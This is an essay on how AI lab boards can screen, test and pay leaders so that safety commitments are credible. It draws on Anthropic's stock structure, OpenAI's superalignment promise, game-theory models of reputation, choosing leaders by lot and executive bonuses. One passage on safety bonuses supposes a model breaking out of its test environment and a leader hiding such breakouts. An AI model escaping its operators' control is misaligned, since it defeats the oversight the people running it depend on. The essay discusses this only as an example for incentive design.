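Anthropic has tied employees' voting power to their charitable pledges. Its Class E stock gives employees other than the co-founders a vote on a few matters but no claim on profits. In thezvi's reading of the S-1, an employee's votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. Employees can join the founders, who vote through their own company, to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

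The rule gives the most votes to people who have given up some of their financial interest in the company, which should make them less likely to vote for a launch just to enrich themselves. People who care only about money will mostly keep their shares and get few votes.

The pledge does less to keep out people who want power, because they get votes in return for their money. For most employees, however, that would be a poor bargain, because Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026 and one person's votes would rarely decide anything. This makes an ordinary employee's pledge more believable than the same pledge from someone who runs the company.

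The rule also bases votes on the amount pledged rather than the share of wealth given up. An employee with $100 million in shares who pledges a tenth of them gets about twice as many votes as one who has $5 million and pledges all of it. Early employees own more, so they can get more votes while giving up a smaller share of their wealth. Gifts to any charity count, so a pledge to an animal shelter would earn as many votes as an equal pledge to AI safety research.

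### Staff who put their shares at risk

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left the company in 2024. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. The New York Times reported that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, and he said they made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

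After the terms became public, Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision. OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares, so Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he could not have known this would happen when he refused to sign.

On those figures, Kokotajlo would have been left with about $300,000, while Amodei will have billions after giving up a similar percentage of his Anthropic shares. Kokotajlo's choice was also more closely connected to safety, because he was protecting his freedom to warn people about OpenAI. If he thought this freedom would avoid $100 million of expected harm, a figure invented for illustration, he was willing to give up 1.7 cents for each dollar of harm avoided, about twice Ames's limit. A larger estimate of the harm would imply a lower rate.

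NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 before his equity had vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans. Unlike Kokotajlo, who had risked shares he had already earned, Coxon gave up shares he would have received by staying. But he left two months before Anthropic's record share sale, when he had good reason to think those shares would be valuable.

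Neither man was competing to run a lab, so each had much less to gain from being believed than a candidate for chief executive does. Each could expect some attention and perhaps a career as a critic, but was unlikely to make a billion dollars. People also resign because they are unhappy or have quarrelled with a manager, so a board would still need to ask why someone left.

A board could look for a head of safety or an outside director among people who have resigned on principle. If boards did this regularly, though, ambitious employees would learn that a principled resignation could lead to a better post, and resignations would become less informative. Resigning also takes committed people out of the lab and leaves decisions to those who stay. It is therefore an awkward signal for a sitting leader, who can protect the mission only by remaining in charge.

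### Promises that a company can rewrite

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much cleverer than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024.

Fortune (2024) reports that Leike said it had become clear that management did not intend to give his team the promised resources. OpenAI then disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. Greg Brockman responded with a post describing OpenAI's overall strategy.

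The promise was weaker than it sounded even before this dispute. It applied to computing power that OpenAI had already secured, and the company was growing fast. If a lab has 100 units of computing power, promises 20 and then grows tenfold, the promised units are only 2 per cent of its new total. OpenAI also set no public timetable, so a team that had received very little after ten months could not easily prove that the company had broken the promise. OpenAI could say that it still had three years to deliver.

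Anthropic's best-known promise was more specific. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more dangerous, the company committed to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

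Jared Kaplan, Anthropic co-founder and chief scientist, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Kaplan's reason may be sound, since even a highly committed leader would not make sacrifices for a pause that prevents no harm.

Rivals were already racing when Anthropic promised to pause training, so it could have included an exception from the start for when a rival was close behind. That promise would have sounded less impressive, but outsiders would have better understood what Anthropic was committing to. Instead, Anthropic benefited from a stronger promise for more than two years, then withdrew it without ever having to stop training under it.

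Both companies could change their promises themselves, and investors do not seem to have punished either much. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when the jury decided Musk's lawsuit in 2026, according to KTVU, and Anthropic held its record share sale nine months after it dropped the pause. The companies may have suffered in other ways, since OpenAI lost Leike to a competitor. Still, these promises look closer to the one with a $5 million penalty in the failed safety test example than to the one with a $100 million penalty.

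### Amodei's promise on listing day

Hindustan Times reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amodei made a new promise that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that it would not bend to business or political pressure, and that the money it had raised strengthened its resolve.

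Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed just over three weeks earlier, gives investors a different impression. According to thezvi, Anthropic agrees in the filing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together. Its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if this fails. thezvi thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

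The two statements can be reconciled if Amodei meant that Anthropic will test each of its own models for as long as necessary, while the S-1 is about slowing the whole field's progress. On that reading, he has promised thorough testing but has not committed Anthropic to falling behind its rivals to complete it. If thorough testing took a year while rivals kept releasing models, Anthropic would have to choose between finishing the tests and keeping up, and neither statement settles which it would choose.

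Different audiences may explain some of the contrast. People who worry about AI want to hear that a company will accept losses, while people buying its shares would rather hear that it won't. Telling investors that safety may cost them money might therefore seem more believable than a speech. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. But such warnings also protect a company if shareholders sue, so Boyd's lawyers would have included one too. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed, since the shares sold for $83, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had aimed for.

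Amodei has a reasonable case that the share sale makes delay easier to afford. Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and the sale brought in about $79 billion more. Anthropic also owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so during a six-month halt Anthropic would owe $22 billion to $32 billion whether or not it used the computers, and it has the money to pay. A leader who decided against a long delay would be more likely to blame competition than cost, and Anthropic has already told its investors how much it fears falling behind.

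## Tests, track records and trial periods

A leader who sends a costly signal chooses what to give up and when, so Boyd can look for a sacrifice that seems large but matters little to him. In screening, the principal sets the terms and learns from how candidates respond. Insurers screen customers by selling one policy with full cover and a cheaper one under which the customer pays the first part of any claim. People who expect to stay healthy tend to take the cheaper policy, and the insurer learns more from that choice than from asking about their health.

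### A choice between two contracts

Suppose a board offers every candidate two contracts. One pays $520,000 a year, but the directors make the final decisions about training and release. The other pays $300,000 a year and lets the leader delay any model, but directors and outside testers can inspect all of the leader's work and block any release.

The table uses invented figures to show what each contract is worth to three kinds of candidate, in thousands of dollars a year. Each candidate could earn $500,000 elsewhere. The second number in each sum is the value the candidate places on the mission or the power.

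| Candidate | High pay, little control | Low pay, tight oversight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 520 + 50 = 570 | 300 + 300 = 600 | Low pay |
| Money-driven | 520 + 0 = 520 | 300 + 0 = 300 | High pay |
| Power-driven | 520 + 20 = 540 | 300 + 150 = 450 | High pay |

The committed candidate takes the pay cut because only the low-pay contract lets her stop a dangerous release. She gives up little by accepting oversight, since she has no plans that the directors would want to block. The power-driven candidate would value an unchecked post at much more than $150,000 on top of his salary, so he would lose a great deal under oversight.

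The board could keep both uncommitted candidates out by offering only the low-pay contract, because each could do better elsewhere. If the board wants their skills, it can offer the high-pay contract as well. It can then hire an able manager who doesn't share the mission, knowing not to leave release decisions to him.

A board needs to know roughly what candidates want before it can write such a menu. If the high-pay salary rose above $550,000, the committed candidate would choose it too. The oversight also has to last. Suppose the power-driven candidate expects the directors to relax after two years, after which his power would be worth $400,000 a year to him. Over ten years, the power would be worth an average of $350,000 a year. The low-pay contract would then be worth $650,000 a year to him, so he would take it and the board would mistake him for a committed leader.

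### The adviser who tells the truth until it matters

Someone who expects the checks to loosen has a reason to behave well until they do. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this problem using a listener who has to decide whether to trust an adviser. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener can judge the adviser only by the adviser's actions.

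A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the enemy reasons. Each year a lab's leader tells the board whether a new model is safe. The leader may be Ames, who always tells the truth, or Boyd, the enemy, who could profit by hiding a fault. Boyd can deceive the board only once, because it would find out afterwards and never believe him again. Each year there is also a 20 per cent chance that he leaves the post for some other reason, so he counts a gain one year away at 80 per cent of its value. Lying would earn him $1 million in the first year, $2 million in the second, $4 million in the third, $20 million in the fourth or $5 million in the fifth.

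| Year | Gain from lying now ($ million) | Expected gain from waiting ($ million) | What Boyd does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.2 | Tells the truth |
| 2 | 2 | 12.8 | Tells the truth |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | Tells the truth |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | Lies |

Both leaders are certain to tell the truth for three years. A board that began with even odds should therefore still have even odds at the start of the fourth year, even though it has received three accurate reports and may feel that its leader has earned its trust.

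In Sobel's full model, the listener anticipates this and relies less on the adviser when the stakes are high. The enemy may also lie only some of the time. If he were sure to lie in a given year, telling the truth that year would convince the listener that he was a friend, and that reputation could be worth more to him than the lie. Suppose Boyd lies half the time in years when he is tempted to. A true report in such a year raises the board's belief that it has Ames from 50 to 67 per cent, because Boyd might have lied.

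Later work on reputation has found much the same pattern. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) say that people typically build trust early and then destroy it by exploiting it. This can happen even when the listener has only a little doubt. Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a small doubt about what a player wants can make reputation worth protecting, even in a game with a known last round. But in the last round there is no future trust left to protect, so a board that limits its leader's term should watch the final year most closely.

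Sobel's model also gives boards some reason for optimism. Even an enemy is a reliable adviser while his future in the post is worth more to him than what he would gain by lying now. Sobel uses this to explain how long relationships can work without binding contracts. It is less reassuring at an AI lab if each AI system is more valuable and more dangerous than the last, because the temptation to lie keeps growing.

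Worrying about reputation can also make a committed leader less honest. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants but fears looking biased. Suppose seven models in ten are safe. Ames would approve seven in ten and Boyd would approve them all, so each approval makes the board less confident that its leader is Ames. The first approval lowers that confidence from 50 to 41 per cent. Ames can protect her reputation by recommending a delay she thinks is unnecessary. She might do this for the sake of the mission, so that the directors believe her when a model is dangerous. Morris shows that if the adviser cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. A board that treats every delay as proof of good character may therefore get needless delays and learn nothing about its leader.

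### What ten clean tests are worth

Suppose a board starts with even odds that its leader is committed, and that a committed leader passes every test. If an opportunist passes each test with probability q, then after n clean tests the chance that the leader is committed is

1 / (1 + qⁿ)

The table gives the result for different values of q, treating the tests as independent.

| Opportunist's chance of passing each test | After one clean test | After three | After ten |
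|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51.3% | 53.8% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 55.6% | 66.1% | 90.3% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 88.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

If an opportunist would pass each test 95 per cent of the time, ten passes raise the board's belief that a leader is committed to safety only to about 63 per cent. If an opportunist would pass each test half the time, ten passes leave almost no doubt. Passing a single test that an opportunist would pass one time in ten is slightly stronger evidence than passing ten tests, each of which he would pass eight times in ten.

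Even 63 per cent may be too high, because an opportunist who has learned to pass one test can usually pass the next. If 95 per cent of opportunists always recognise a test and behave well, and the other 5 per cent always fail, the first test catches one opportunist in twenty and the next nine catch no more. After ten clean tests the board's belief is 51.3 per cent, the same as after one.

To learn more, a board has to make q smaller. It can set a test that Boyd would rather fail, because passing would mean giving up too much of what he wants. A candidate gives up nothing by answering an interview question about safety well, but a power-driven candidate who signs away the right to release models without the directors' consent gives up much of what he came for. The board can also look at decisions the candidate made without knowing anyone was watching, since he had no reason to fake a commitment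 to safety.

A board that watches a leader in secret has to decide when to act on what it learns. Bils and colleagues study a spy who may have secret intelligence about an opponent and holds off using it so that the opponent keeps acting openly. A board with a confidential source inside the lab would face a similar choice. If it confronts the leader over the first small breach, he may guess that someone is reporting on him and hide larger ones. If it waits, it lets small breaches pass and risks missing its chance to prevent a serious one. Ames might also object to secret tests, which matters to a board that depends on her candour. The board can avoid most of these problems by looking at decisions the candidate made before being considered for the job.

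### References and past decisions

Former subordinates often know about such decisions. They saw how the candidate treated a tester who brought bad news when no director was present. Their accounts are useful only if the board chooses which ones to call.

Suppose two finalists, Ames and Boyd, have each managed forty people. Thirty-six of Ames's former staff would say that she took safety seriously, but only twelve of Boyd's would say it of him. If each finalist supplies three names, the board hears three favourable references for both. If the board instead draws three names at random from each full list, all three references are favourable 72 per cent of the time for Ames and 2 per cent of the time for Boyd. A board that thought a finalist equally likely to be like Ames or like Boyd could be 97 per cent sure, after three favourable references from a random draw, that the finalist was like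 Ames.

Real references are much less reliable than this. Former staff may hold grudges or want a job at the new company, and some may have signed promises not to criticise their old employer, as OpenAI once asked departing employees to do. A board can ask the candidate to arrange releases from any such promises before it calls them. It can also ask about events instead of character. A question like "Did she ever postpone a launch, and what did she lose by it?" is harder to answer with empty praise, and the board can check the answer against emails and dates.

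The board should likewise ask candidates for a full list of the launches they oversaw, with the known faults and what each delay would have cost. Anyone who has spent twenty years in management can find one occasion when they put caution first, but a full list also includes the occasions when they didn't. The board can then look for decisions where Ames and Boyd would have chosen differently from each other because the personal loss was large relative to the harm avoided. If a candidate has never faced such a decision, a spotless record is weak evidence of safety commitment.

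### Starting small

A donor who can't learn enough from a leader's past can make a small grant and see how the leader uses it. The economist Joel Watson modelled partnerships in which each side doubts the other's intentions. The partners begin with low stakes and raise them over time, so an early betrayal does less damage.

*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) examines a different relationship, where the person receiving advice is the one with hidden motives, and finds that the stakes grow over time when the possible conflict of interest is large. A safety researcher who doesn't know whether the leader will fix a fault or conceal it is in a similar position, and might start by reporting a minor one.

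The first grant can be too small to reveal anything. Suppose a donor has $100 million to give a lab in two grants and thinks there is an even chance that its leader is committed to safety. An uncommitted leader, or opportunist, would spend one of the grants on a race for market share instead of safety. The donor would find out afterwards and stop paying. Half of opportunists are patient and value a dollar from the second grant at 80 cents today, while the rest value it at 20 cents. The table shows the donor's expected loss under four grant schedules.

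| First grant ($ million) | Second grant ($ million) | Opportunists who misuse the first | Opportunists who misuse the second | Expected loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | All | None | 50 |
| 10 | 90 | None | All | 45 |
| 20 | 80 | The impatient | The patient | 25 |
| 45 | 55 | All | None | 22.5 |

With a first grant of $10 million, every opportunist behaves well and waits for the $90 million, so the donor learns nothing from a successful trial. A first grant of $45 million tempts even patient opportunists to misbehave, so the donor loses more at the start but doesn't give a dishonest leader the rest. The best schedule depends on how patient opportunists are, which a donor can only guess. A series of gradually larger grants would make a wrong guess matter less, but it would slow down a committed leader who needs the money now.

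Boards face the same problem when they appoint an interim chief executive. Six months is long enough to check whether a person can run the company. But an interim leader who wants the permanent post knows that the board is watching and has a strong reason to be careful until it decides. The trial is more useful if the leader faces a costly decision during it, such as whether to delay a model that has failed a test. A board could time the trial to include a major release, as long as the board keeps the power to stop that release.

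### Fitness tests and private conduct

In Britain, a regulator must approve a bank's senior managers before they take up their posts, and it considers their honesty, reputation, competence and financial soundness. The European Central Bank vets the directors of the largest banks in the euro area. A government could require similar approval for the people who decide when a powerful AI model is ready for release.

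These tests are hard to evaluate. Nobody sees how a rejected candidate would have run the bank, and some may withdraw before the regulator rejects them. Executives who pass also work under close supervision, so their good conduct may have little to do with the test. A regulator can more plausibly keep out someone with a record of dishonesty than identify which of two respectable bankers would accept a loss to protect the public.

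Research gives some support to checking executives' records outside work. *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2015) found that chief executives and chief financial officers who had broken the law before were more likely to commit fraud.

Chief executives with a legal record are more likely to commit fraud, but the record isn't a good test on its own because fraud is rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 chief executives commit fraud, and 20 per cent of those have a legal record, compared with 5 per cent of the honest ones. A board that rejected everyone with a record would turn away 4 fraudsters and 49 honest people, and would miss the other 16 fraudsters. It would do better to treat a record as a reason to ask more questions.

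Davidson and colleagues found no link between executives' taste for luxury and their own propensity to commit fraud, but they found that chief executives who lived lavishly oversaw weaker checks on their companies' accounts. The second result may be more useful for an AI lab, where a leader can do harm without breaking the law by letting others skip tests. But the study measured accounting, and a leader's spending may not predict how well their lab tests models. Candidates could also give up luxuries more easily than change their character, so luxury would become a poor guide once they knew boards looked at it.

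### Drawing lots

All these methods depend on the board's judgement, and an ambitious candidate will work hard to influence it. One defence is to shortlist qualified people and draw the winner by lot. After powerful families corrupted appointments at the University of Basel, a 1718 law introduced this kind of draw for new professors. If there were more than three eligible candidates, the electors were divided by lot into three groups. Each group nominated one person by secret vote, and a second lot decided between the nominees. A family that controlled one group could give its candidate only a one-in-three chance. The Coptic Church still chooses its pope by lot from three candidates.

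Berger, Osterloh and colleagues describe these precedents in *How to prevent leadership hubris* (2020) and argue that drawing lots also improves how leaders behave once they have power. In their view, winning a competition confirms an overconfident person's belief that they are exceptional and entitled to more, unless the person knows that they won partly by luck.

An experiment in Zurich tested this on 864 students in groups of six. Everyone answered general-knowledge questions. In a third of the groups the top scorer became leader, in another third the leader was picked at random from all six, and in the rest the leader was picked at random from the top three. The leader then decided how to divide some money. An equal split gave everyone 210 units, worth about $23. The most selfish split gave the leader 370 units and the other five 10 each. Compared with the equal split, the leader gained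 160 units and the others lost 1,000 in total.

Among leaders who had overestimated their own quiz scores, 11 of the 28 chosen by competition picked one of the two most selfish splits, compared with 3 of the 25 chosen by lot from the top three. Berger and colleagues also considered whether the quiz winners had earned a larger share. They asked another 168 people which split was most appropriate, and only 7 per cent of those asked about the competition chose a selfish one.

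Overall, however, the draw made little difference. Of the 48 leaders selected by each method, 15 chose a selfish split after the competition and 13 after the draw from the top three. Overconfident leaders behaved better under the draw, but the others behaved worse, with 10 of 23 choosing selfishly, compared with 4 of 20 after the competition. Berger and colleagues set this result aside because their theory concerns overconfident people. A board has to take it into account because it could end up with either kind of leader.

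The draw also produced less able leaders, who had answered 12.1 questions correctly on average, compared with 15.5 for the competition winners and 11.8 for leaders drawn from the whole group. Berger and colleagues argue mathematically that a well-designed draw always beats competition, but they assume that any element of chance completely removes the temptation that winning creates. They acknowledge that students in a short experiment may not behave like executives, but suggest that the effect could be larger among chief executives, whom earlier research found to be more narcissistic than students.

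Rost, Osterloh and colleagues (2021), in *Mit Losglück zum Manager*, a German magazine article in favour of choosing managers by lot, admit that most people find the idea absurd and expect a draw to pick the lucky and stupid instead of the best. A careful shortlist answers much of that objection. A more serious objection is that a draw ignores what the board knows about the people on the list. Suppose one of two finalists is committed to safety, so a draw would pick her half the time. If the board's references and tests would have picked her 70 per cent of the time, the draw makes things worse. If a charming rival has misled the directors so badly that they would pick her only 40 per cent of the time, the draw helps, but the directors are unlikely to know they have been misled.

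The experiment can't show whether choosing leaders by lot would keep power-seekers out, because the students didn't choose to stand for leadership and couldn't lobby for it. In principle, a draw from three makes lobbying pointless once the shortlist is fixed, and someone who wants power badly may not want to spend years preparing for a one-in-three chance. But they can still lobby to get on the shortlist, and if shortlisting rewards ambition, all three candidates may be power-seekers. A draw is also easier to use for an outside director's seat than for the chief executive's post at a lab whose founder would have to agree to take part.

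## Paying leaders for safety

A board that cannot tell Ames from Boyd, or that already has a founder in charge, can still change what its leader gains from each decision. Most companies do this with bonuses and shares. These work well for goals a board can measure, such as sales, but they can lead people to neglect goals it can't measure.

### When the board can measure only revenue

The standard analysis, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), begins with a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill pupils in basic skills and give up promoting curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover.

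In their model, the agent divides attention among several tasks. Suppose a lab's leader divides effort between revenue and safety, and the board can measure only revenue. The leader is happy to put in 10 units of effort in total, but any effort beyond that reduces the leader's wellbeing by (total effort − 10)²/2. The lab produces value equal to revenue effort multiplied by safety effort, so it produces none if the leader entirely neglects either one.

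| Bonus per unit of revenue effort | Revenue effort | Safety effort | Value produced | Leader's effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Without a bonus, the leader doesn't mind how the 10 units are divided and agrees to the even split the board asks for. With even a small bonus for revenue, every unit spent on safety costs the leader money, so the leader puts all 10 into revenue. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in a case like this. Their result holds even for an agent who doesn't mind risk, whereas economists had usually explained flat pay by people's dislike of uncertain income.

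The bank Wells Fargo rewarded its branch staff for meeting demanding sales targets. In 2016, regulators found that employees had opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank could count new accounts every day, but it took years to learn how many of them customers wanted.

Effort rarely shifts as completely as in the table. In a more general version of the model, if we ignore the leader's dislike of risk, the best bonus for revenue is

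R − k × S

Here R is the value of one more unit of revenue effort, S is the value of one more unit of safety effort, and k is how much safety effort each extra unit of revenue effort displaces. If R is 5, S is 8 and k is 0.25, the best bonus is 3. If k rises to 0.75, the formula gives −1, so the board would like to penalise revenue. Since a leader can avoid a penalty by selling less, the board does best to pay no bonus.

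If the two tasks help each other, k is negative and the board should reward revenue more. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's share prospectus describes AI capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing" at the company. That may be true of research that makes a model both more reliable and easier to control, but it is much less likely to be true of holding back a finished model for six months.

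Flat pay also works only if the leader will do some safety work without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume this, on the grounds that people enjoy work up to a point. Ames fits the assumption. Boyd may fit it too when the board asks for another week of testing, but not when a delay would cost him $50 million in influence, because a flat salary wouldn't compensate him for that loss.

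A board can also give the tasks it can measure to one person and the rest to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it should do so, and pay strong bonuses only to the first person. A lab could put its head of sales on commission and its head of testing on a fixed salary. The chief executive still has to settle disputes between them, so a large revenue bonus for the chief executive would undo the separation by giving them a reason to favour sales.

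Founders with large shareholdings are a different case because they have a reason to protect the company's long-term value. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare fast-food managers, who typically get no bonus for sales or profit, with franchise owners, who keep at least 90 per cent of their sales. Strong sales incentives are less dangerous for owners because they also bear the loss if they ruin the restaurant's reputation. But a lab's share price leaves out most of the harm that an accident would do to people other than its shareholders.

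### A bonus for avoiding catastrophe

A board might try to correct this by paying the leader a bonus for every year without a catastrophe. Suppose caution lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and costs the leader $100 million. Being careful raises the leader's chance of collecting the bonus by only 0.001, so the bonus has to satisfy

0.001 × bonus ≥ $100 million

The bonus must therefore be at least $100 billion, or about 9 per cent of Anthropic's value at its offer price. The board would almost certainly have to pay it, because even a careless leader usually gets through the year without a catastrophe.

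A committed leader needs a smaller bonus. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, caution avoids as much expected harm as the six-month delay did, so Ames would be willing to bear $80 million of the cost herself and Boyd $10 million. Ames's bonus has to make up only the remaining $20 million, so $20 billion is enough, while Boyd needs $90 billion. Even Ames's bonus is twice the $10 billion of expected harm it prevents.

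In theory, the board could get its money back by charging the leader for the job, but hardly anyone could pay enough. A leader who paid nearly $100 billion on the first day and got $100 billion back after a safe year would have the right incentive at little cost to the lab. Anyone able to pay that much would probably want the job for reasons that should worry the board.

A fine imposed afterwards would also have to be $100 billion. By then the lab might be bankrupt and the leader might have spent the money. In the worst catastrophes that people who work on AI safety worry about, nobody would be left to collect the fine.

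Shares already contain a small bonus of this kind, because a catastrophe could make them worthless. For a leader with Dario Amodei's listed holding of about $20.4 billion, lowering the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $20.4 million, while a delay that cuts the share price by 1 per cent loses $204 million. The leader's financial incentive to release the model is therefore ten times the incentive to delay it, and pledging most of the shares to charity doesn't change that ratio.

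Boards could instead pay leaders for avoiding more common events, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. Suppose caution costs the leader $100 million and lowers the chance of a serious breakout from 30 to 20 per cent a year. A bonus of $1 billion for a year without one would cover that cost. But the leader is usually among the first to hear about a breakout. If a careless leader can hide nine in ten of them, the board sees a clean record in 97 per cent of years, compared with 80 per cent for a careful and honest leader, so the bonus would reward hiding breakouts more than preventing them.

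### Companies that paid for safety

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig that Transocean owned and BP was leasing, killed eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees. Safety determined a quarter of the annual cash bonus for Transocean's executives, and for 2010 they received about two-thirds of that portion. The company told shareholders that 2010 was its "best year in safety performance". After a public outcry it apologised for the wording, and the executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

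Transocean had not falsified its figures. One of its two safety measures was the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, a common industry statistic in which a death counts the same as a cut that needs stitches. Suppose a company's staff work 40 million hours a year, and it has 160 injuries one year. The next year it has 140, plus nine deaths in an explosion. The total is 149, so the injury rate still falls from 0.80 to about 0.75. A drilling company can also lower this rate by preventing falls and crushed fingers, without doing anything about the pressure in its wells.

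An AI lab could easily make the same mistake by paying its leader to reduce harmful chatbot answers, which happen every day. Reducing them is worthwhile, but it gives little indication of whether the next model could escape its operators' control.

Many companies now pay executives partly for meeting environmental and social targets. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita found that just over half of the large American companies in the S&P 100 index used such targets. They argue that the targets cover only a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups, so by Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning the targets could leave those groups worse off overall. They found that outsiders could hardly ever tell whether a target was demanding or just a way to pay the chief executive more.

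*ESG Overperformance?*, a later paper by Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett (2024), supports that suspicion. Only 2 per cent of the large companies it compared reported missing all their environmental and social targets, while 22 per cent reported missing all their financial ones. The gap is more likely to exist because boards set easy social targets than because executives are unusually good at meeting them.

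The targets may still do some good. *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Shira Cohen, Igor Kadach and colleagues, 2023) found that environmental and social results improved after listed companies in many countries adopted this kind of pay, though financial results did not. Companies that adopt such targets may already have decided to improve, so the pay may not be the cause. Carbon emissions are also a much better target than the chance of an AI catastrophe, because a company can measure them every year.

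Microsoft tied its senior leaders' pay to security in 2024, after a US government review blamed avoidable errors at the company for an intrusion into officials' email. It announced that from July a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's annual bonus would depend on cybersecurity. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year that had just ended and got about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63 per cent, to about $79 million, because most of it came in stock.

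Nadella's request put some of his own money behind the new policy. But for an ordinary executive with a similar package, the stock would matter much more than the security score. To judge how much a safety target matters, a board should compare the pay tied to it with everything else the leader gains from a launch, including the rise in the value of shares they already hold.

Boeing made a larger change after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Financial results had determined three-quarters of annual bonuses in its airliner business, but from 2024 safety and quality determined 60 per cent. Boeing can count defects and unfinished work on every aircraft, so it has better measures than an AI lab. Even so, the effect of the bonuses is hard to separate from that of other changes, because the US aviation regulator also limited production of the 737 MAX and Boeing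 replaced its chief executive.

### Deferred pay and clawback

When a risky decision can take years to go wrong, a company can hold back part of an executive's pay until the results are clearer. A deferred award is paid years later and can shrink or disappear before then. A clawback lets the company recover money it has already paid. Banks have the most experience with both, because loans that look profitable this year can fail long after the bonus is paid.

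Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two American investment banks that collapsed in 2008, show why the timing matters. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. These sums were well above the value of the shares they held at the start of the period, so the executives came out ahead even though their remaining shares lost nearly all their value. Many people had assumed that the executives lost everything along with the other shareholders.

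This does not prove that pay caused the collapse. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, 2011) found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were closer to shareholders', and some evidence that they did worse. Chief executives also lost heavily on shares they had not sold, which suggests that many did not see the crisis coming. Deferring pay can discourage leaders from taking risks they recognise, but it does little to stop them taking risks they sincerely believe are small.

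Deferring share sales can give leaders a financial reason to be cautious. Suppose rushing a model out raises a lab's share price by 5 per cent now, but leaves an even chance that a serious fault comes to light in three years and lowers the price by 30 per cent of its pre-release level. A leader with $100 million in shares who can sell after one year gains $5 million. A leader who must hold them for five years expects to lose $10 million, because the shares are equally likely to end up 5 per cent higher or 25 per cent lower. The longer wait discourages rushing only because the fault is fairly likely, appears within five years and lowers the share price.

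From 2016, British regulators made the most senior bankers wait up to seven years for parts of their bonuses, but they shortened the wait in 2025. Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp show in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022) that very long compulsory deferral can backfire, because a bank that has to pay later may give its managers weaker incentives to control risk. In their model, moderate deferral reliably helps when managers have good outside offers, as the leaders of AI labs do.

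Clawback works best when the company survives and can show what someone did wrong. In 2017 Wells Fargo's board announced it was taking back a further $75 million from two former executives over the unauthorised accounts. It could do so because the bank had survived, the facts were on record and much of the pay was in stock options it could cancel.

Anthropic's policy is narrower. It lets the company recover pay after it has to correct its financial accounts, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. American stock exchanges have required listed companies to have such a policy since 2023. Under that rule alone, a leader who hid a failed safety test could keep the money as long as the accounts were accurate. The board could extend the policy to cover misleading the directors or outside testers about a model's risks. An independent investigator can establish such misconduct before it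 leads to a disaster.

### What lab leaders gain from their pay

Amodei received $17.96 million from Anthropic in 2025. This included a salary of $654,167, about $9.3 million in restricted stock (shares he receives later if he stays) and about $4 million in stock options. Most of the remaining $4 million went on personal security and a share buyback. Courtney Yu of Equilar, a firm that collects data on executive pay, called the total low for a company of Anthropic's size, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*.

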